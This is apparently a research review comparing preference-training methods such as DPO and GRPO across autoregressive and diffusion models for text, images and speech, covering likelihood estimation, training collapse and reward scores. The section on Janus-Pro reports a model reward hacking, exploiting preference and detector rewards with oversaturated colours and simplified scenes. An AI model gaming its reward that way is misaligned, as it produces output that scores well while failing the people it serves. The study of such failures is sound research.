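To compare language and image models fairly, researchers would train one of each on pairs with one safe and one unsafe output, then fine-tune both on harmless data. They would measure how often each model produces harmful output before and after every stage, on ordinary and hostile prompts. Comparing each model with its original version would avoid treating a harmful sentence and a harmful picture as equally bad.

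## Telling the effect of the generator from the effect of the medium

Most research on preference training uses either autoregressive models that write text or diffusion models that make images, so a comparison between them varies the generator, the medium, the training data and the reward together. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, for example, the chat model wrote its own training answers, and a judge model classified them. The pictures used in SD1.5's preference training came largely from other, better models, and people chose between the pictures. If likelihood displacement does more damage in one of these experiments than in the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

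Two less common kinds of model make it easier to change one thing at a time:

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Llama, Pythia, Qwen: most of the evidence on DPO's side effects | Janus-Pro: online reinforcement learning |
| Diffusion | LLaDA, Dream: DPO and online reinforcement learning | Stable Diffusion, FLUX: Diffusion-DPO and online reinforcement learning |

A problem that LLaDA and Stable Diffusion have but Llama doesn't probably comes from the generator. If Janus-Pro and Stable Diffusion have a problem that Llama doesn't, it more likely comes from the medium or from the rewards used for images.

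### How a diffusion model writes text

Most diffusion language models hide tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. At noise level t, between 0 and 1, the forward process replaces each token of an answer with a mask symbol with probability t. The network takes the partly masked answer as input and predicts all the hidden tokens at once, with a softmax over the vocabulary for each. The sampler starts with a fully masked answer and fills in some of the tokens at each step, often those the network predicts with the highest confidence.

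The network's token probabilities are exact for any one masked version, but the probability of the finished answer is again out of reach. The tokens of a ten-token answer could have appeared in more than 3.6 million different orders, and the total runs over all of them. Researchers therefore use an ELBO:

ELBO = average over t and masks of (1/t) · (sum of log p over the hidden tokens)

In practice they estimate this average from a few random draws, so the estimate can vary a lot. Take an answer of four tokens. If t is 0.5 and the two hidden tokens have log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.9, the estimate is −2.4. If t is 0.1 and one token with a log-probability of −0.9 is hidden, the estimate is −9. If no tokens are hidden, it is 0.

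A masked diffusion model thus has an intractable likelihood, like Stable Diffusion, and a fixed vocabulary, like Llama. But it learns to choose among tokens, whereas Stable Diffusion learns to predict noise by regression. A difference between LLaDA and Llama could therefore come from masking in particular rather than from diffusion in general.

### DPO with an estimated likelihood

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, applied DPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the four log-probabilities in the loss with ELBOs. Let s be β times the resulting difference of differences, and ŝ its estimate from random masks. The estimate is right on average, but the loss −log σ(ŝ) is too high on average, because the logistic loss is curved. The derivation of Diffusion-DPO accepts the same gap, whereas Zhu and colleagues treat it as a bias to reduce. They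 prove that

bias of the loss ≤ average of √Var(ŝ)

added variance of a pair's loss ≤ 4 · average of Var(ŝ)

Reducing the variance of ŝ therefore tightens both limits, but they are still loose. In the team's best setting the variance of ŝ was 1.0, which allows a bias of up to about 1, more than the loss of 0.693 at the start of training. The limits also cover only the error from random sampling. They leave out the difference between the ELBO and the true log-probability because Zhu and colleagues consider it negligible for a well-trained model.

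To reduce the variance, VRPO draws eight masked versions of each answer, uses a different noise level for each, and gives the same versions to the trained model and the reference model. Image training already does the last of these when it gives both models the same noisy image.

LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA after training on 350,000 preference pairs. The table compares several settings and includes results on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Arena-Hard (a test of general chat ability).

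| Masked versions per answer | Same for both models | Variance of ŝ | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 78.6 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 13.9 |
| 4 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 (LLaDA 1.5) | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 14.3 |

The model improved on all nine of the paper's benchmarks with eight versions, but with only one it ended up below its starting point on three of them. Using eight versions takes about eight times as much computation, which an autoregressive model doesn't need because its likelihood is known. In online training on images, by contrast, Choi and colleagues found that using one noise level gave about the same results as using all of them.

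Without shared masks, the variance of ŝ was about 1,000 times higher than with sharing, yet the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks expose the model to more varied data. DPO's loss probably also limits the damage, because its logistic weight always lies between 0 and 1, however wrong the estimate is. The variance of the gradient rose only about fourfold.

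These results show that DPO can improve a diffusion language model, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the gain comes from comparing answers. The team replaced some of the answers in the pairs with outputs from more advanced language models, so ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers might also have improved LLaDA.

### Unpaired ratings and larger models

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter LLaDA without pairs. Their method, ELBO-KTO, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let r be the trained model's ELBO for an answer minus the reference model's, and b the average r in the current batch. With λ as a weight that can differ between good and bad answers, the loss is

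good answer: λ · (1 − σ(β(r − b)))

bad answer: λ · (1 − σ(β(b − r)))

When an automatic judge compared the trained models with the original, their adjusted win rates were 65.9% after training on one dataset and 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. Jindal and colleagues also derive bounds on bias and variance, and these bounds again depend on the noise in the ELBO estimates.

Replacing KTO's usual baseline with b saves computation but has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. In the original KTO, the baseline is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so a good answer can rise above it only by becoming more likely than it was under the reference model. The batch average b can be negative. If r falls by 5 for every answer, good and bad, b also falls by 5 and the ELBO-KTO loss stays the same. The loss therefore allows likelihood displacement for the same reason DPO's does.

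*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest models in this group, with 16 and 100 billion parameters. They generate blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, using diffusion within each block. The DPO stage used 1.5 million pairs, a frozen reference model and a β of 0.1. It estimated each ELBO from a single random draw, the setting that worked worst for LLaDA 1.5. The finished 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.18 across the paper's benchmarks, close to the 73.60 of an autoregressive Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. These scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much DPO contributed, but using one draw per answer evidently didn't ruin the model.

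LLaDA2.0 is a diffusion model, but its β of 0.1 is in the usual range for autoregressive language models. Its ELBO is a sum over tokens, so this supports the view that β is much larger in image papers mostly because the units differ, and that diffusion itself doesn't require such a large β.

LLaDA2.0 would also be a good starting point for a direct comparison, because Bie and colleagues made its models by converting autoregressive ones, Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0. Training an original and its converted version on the same preference pairs would keep the medium, the data and much of the learned knowledge the same.

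### What makes training collapse

Online reinforcement learning on diffusion language models is less stable than these DPO results. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, report that the reward collapsed abruptly after about 300 steps of GRPO when they trained all of a model's weights. GRPO multiplies each update by an importance ratio, the probability of an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A diffusion language model has to estimate this ratio:

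estimated ratio = exp(ELBO_current − ELBO_old) · exp(noise)

An error of 5 in the logarithm of the ratio inflates the ratio by a factor of about 148. Zhong and colleagues saw the ratio for a single answer reach about 100,000. In DPO with β at 0.1, an error of 5 shifts the argument of the logistic function by only 0.5, which changes a weight of 0.50 to 0.62 or 0.38.

GRPO normally clips ratios that are far from 1, but not when a bad answer has a high ratio. In an autoregressive model, such a ratio means that the model has become more likely to give the bad answer, so a large correction makes sense. In a diffusion model, the ratio may be only noise. The resulting large update moves the model away from the older copy, which makes later estimates noisier and further large updates more likely. Clipping every ratio and dividing the update by the sum of the clipped ratios kept training stable for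 more than 1,000 steps.

In *GDSD* (May 2026), Tang, Jiang and colleagues blame bias. They argue that the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is too large to ignore, contrary to what Zhu and colleagues assume. They also note that computing the ELBO involves masking tokens at random, whereas the sampler fills in masks in a different order, such as by confidence, so the model evaluated in training is not quite the one that generated the answers. They say this mismatch can even cause training to collapse.

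The evidence for that last claim is weaker than it sounds. The cited source for collapse caused by the ELBO, Zhong and colleagues, traces the problem to random noise, not to the systematic gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. Their remedy prevented the collapse even though it still uses the ELBO and leaves that gap in place. Noisy ratios can't be the whole explanation either, because the reward also collapsed in a run where the ratio was fixed at 1.

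GDSD avoids the ratio altogether. For each masked version of an answer, it trains the network towards

log p_θ(answer | masked version) − log p_old(answer | masked version) = ψ · A

where A is how far the answer's reward lies above the average and ψ sets the strength. On Sudoku puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Dream, a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, to 91.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 71.8%. With LLaDA the lead was smaller, at 91.0% to 86.0%. About half of the gain on Dream came from centring the network's scores, a step that in theory doesn't change the optimum. The left-hand side of the formula also uses the same token probabilities as the ELBO. GDSD may therefore owe much of its success to having a finite target for every answer, which has also helped in DPO-style methods for both text and images.

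*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced the earlier method, ESPO. ESPO keeps the ELBO but divides the log ratio by the number of tokens. For a 200-token answer, this reduces noise of 5 in the log ratio to 0.025.

As with dispreferred pictures in Diffusion-DPO, lowering a bad answer's ELBO doesn't guarantee that the answer becomes less likely. *SPG* (2025) therefore uses an upper bound for bad answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, tested this and other methods in one shared framework:

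| GSM8K accuracy | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| VRPO | 81.9 | – |
| SPG | 83.5 | 59.4 |
| BGPO, also based on an ELBO | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| CJ-GRPO, based on the sampler's steps | 85.6 | 85.7 |

SPG badly damaged Dream but improved LLaDA, while BGPO improved both. Training with a bound can therefore work, but the result depends heavily on the method and the model. Findings about estimators may also not carry over between media, since CJ-GRPO led on text but estimators based on finished pictures were more efficient for images.

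Some collapses have little to do with likelihood. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) mixed a diffusion language model's own Sudoku answers with better ones from another source and compared all the rewards with one common average. The model's own answers consistently scored below average, so training kept penalizing them. They shortened until their length approached zero and training collapsed. Comparing each group with its own average kept training stable. Nothing in this mechanism requires diffusion, so an autoregressive model could probably fail in the same way.

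### Autoregressive models that make images

An autoregressive image model represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one at a time. It can compute the exact probability of the sequence, so a noisy likelihood estimate can't explain failures in its training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, studied one such model, Janus-Pro-1B.

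The researchers trained the model for about 3,000 steps with different rewards: the preference score HPS, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, a multimodal language model that judges how well the picture matches the prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training with the detector or the language model lowered scores for human preference and visual appeal. Training with HPS alone made composition worse, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

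HPS led to the oversaturated colours also seen in diffusion models. The detector and the prompt judge led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, much as GenEval did in diffusion models. This is good evidence that these exploits come from the reward, not the generator.

Structural faults appeared with every reward. They included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one faulty picture and one without visible faults, and compared the scores within each pair. HPS scored the faultless picture higher 53% of the time, no better than chance. An aesthetic scorer did so only 42% of the time, and the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs. Such rewards therefore give a model little training signal to correct anatomy.

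It is less clear whether training caused the faults. The table compares the original model with several trained versions on WISE, a separate benchmark. ArtifactReward is the paper's own reward for pictures without structural faults.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Object detector | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
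| HPS and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Ordinary rewards made the pictures more realistic on this benchmark, whereas simple reward hacking should have made them worse. Training on these rewards did not meaningfully raise the ArtifactReward score, which suggests that many of the faults persisted. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism, but somewhat reduced visual appeal when combined with HPS.

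Distorted pictures can also come from a model that predicts discrete tokens rather than continuous values. Janus-Pro is such a model, and its pictures became oversaturated and contained impossible objects, so individually valid tokens can evidently combine into a bad picture.

This work used online reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about DPO. Training such a model on pairs of images would be especially informative because researchers could measure likelihood displacement directly, without relying on denoising errors.

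### One speech task, three generators

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of DPO across generators comes from speech. *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO to an autoregressive model, a masked diffusion model and a flow-matching model, all of which clean up damaged recordings. The medium, task and scorers are the same for all three, but the DPO loss is adapted to each model. It uses log-probabilities of whole sequences for the autoregressive model, log-probabilities of hidden tokens for the masked diffusion model, and velocity errors for the flow-matching model.

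Each model produced several versions of the same recording, and automatic scorers compared them. A version counted as preferred only if it was better in perceived quality, signal quality, spoken content and similarity to the speaker's voice. The table shows NISQA scores for perceived quality on a test set of restored audiobook recordings, and the results of a listening test on the same set.

| | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Flow matching |
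|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3,354 | 69,456 | 3,428 |
| NISQA before DPO | 4.54 | 4.35 | 4.18 |
| NISQA after DPO | 4.92 | 4.87 | 4.83 |
| NISQA gain in a separate test with about 3,000 pairs each | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Listeners preferred the trained model | 54.5% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| No preference | 21.2% | 45.5% | 42.4% |
| Listeners preferred the original | 24.2% | 9.1% | 21.2% |

All three models improved, and by similar amounts when they had similar numbers of pairs. The flow matching model gained the most on NISQA, but it also started lowest. Its gain differed by 0.18 between the two experiments, although both used about 3,000 pairs, so the difference of about 0.15 between generators probably means little. NISQA scores were also used to choose the training pairs, so the listening test is important. But that test was small, possibly with as few as 33 judgements per model, since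 all the percentages are multiples of one in 33.

Zhang and colleagues then trained each model on pairs from the other two. These are the NISQA scores:

| Model being trained | Before DPO | Autoregressive pairs | Masked diffusion pairs | Flow matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 4.54 | 4.87 | 4.60 | 4.78 |
| Masked diffusion | 4.35 | 4.32 | 4.65 | 4.47 |
| Flow matching | 4.18 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 4.65 |

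Every model did best when trained on its own pairs. The team concludes that each architecture has its own direction of improvement, and that pairs from the same architecture provide that direction. But the pairs from a model's own architecture were also that model's own outputs. Training on its own outputs could help a model of any architecture, because the pairs show mistakes the model really makes. Telling these explanations apart would require pairs from a second model with the same architecture.

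To support the idea of a direction, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the preferred and the dispreferred recording in an embedding space and compared these differences across pairs. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.0045 and 0.0102 within an architecture and between 0.0005 and 0.0072 across architectures. Even the highest value corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees, so the differences were almost unrelated. The differences from autoregressive pairs were nearly as similar to those from flow matching pairs (0.0072) as to one another (0.0075).

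Another experiment always used the real, undamaged recording as the preferred sample and the model's output as the dispreferred one. The model soon ranked nearly all pairs correctly and its reward margin became very large, but the quality of its output collapsed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same real recordings brought little lasting improvement but didn't cause a collapse. The collapse therefore seems to come from constantly training the model against its own outputs, much as in the Sudoku experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on the masked diffusion model, so it doesn't show whether the other two would collapse.

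Training on a single score was tested only with the autoregressive model. When NISQA alone chose the pairs, the NISQA score on another test set rose from 4.56 to 4.81, while the score for spoken content fell from 0.788 to 0.785. Requiring all the scorers to agree raised NISQA to 4.85 and the content score to 0.803. This favours combining scorers, but the losses with a single one were too small to count as serious reward hacking. The autoregressive system also isn't purely autoregressive, because a second, non-autoregressive model turns its tokens into detailed sound.

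### Which problems follow the generator

Uncertainty in the likelihood is the clearest effect of the generator, since it occurs in LLaDA, a text model, but not in Janus-Pro, which generates images. The harm depends on the loss. DPO's logistic weight limits the effect of a bad estimate, while GRPO's exponential ratio can magnify it.

The weighting of noise levels seems to depend on the medium instead. In masked text, a token is hidden with probability t and its loss is weighted by 1/t, so every noise level has the same total weight on average. For images, the ELBO gives much more weight to the lowest noise levels. This may be why LLaDA can train with the ELBO's own weights, which performed worst in the comparison by Choi and colleagues.

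Exploits such as saturated colours and empty backgrounds depend on the reward, though the medium limits which exploits are possible. For example, both autoregressive and diffusion text models can change the length of an answer.

Likelihood displacement should not depend on the generator, because the condition on the gradients applies to any network trained with DPO's loss. Researchers could test this mathematical prediction by training the three models from Zhang and colleagues' speech study on the same pairs and tracking the preferred recording's log-probability, ELBO or velocity error, depending on the model.
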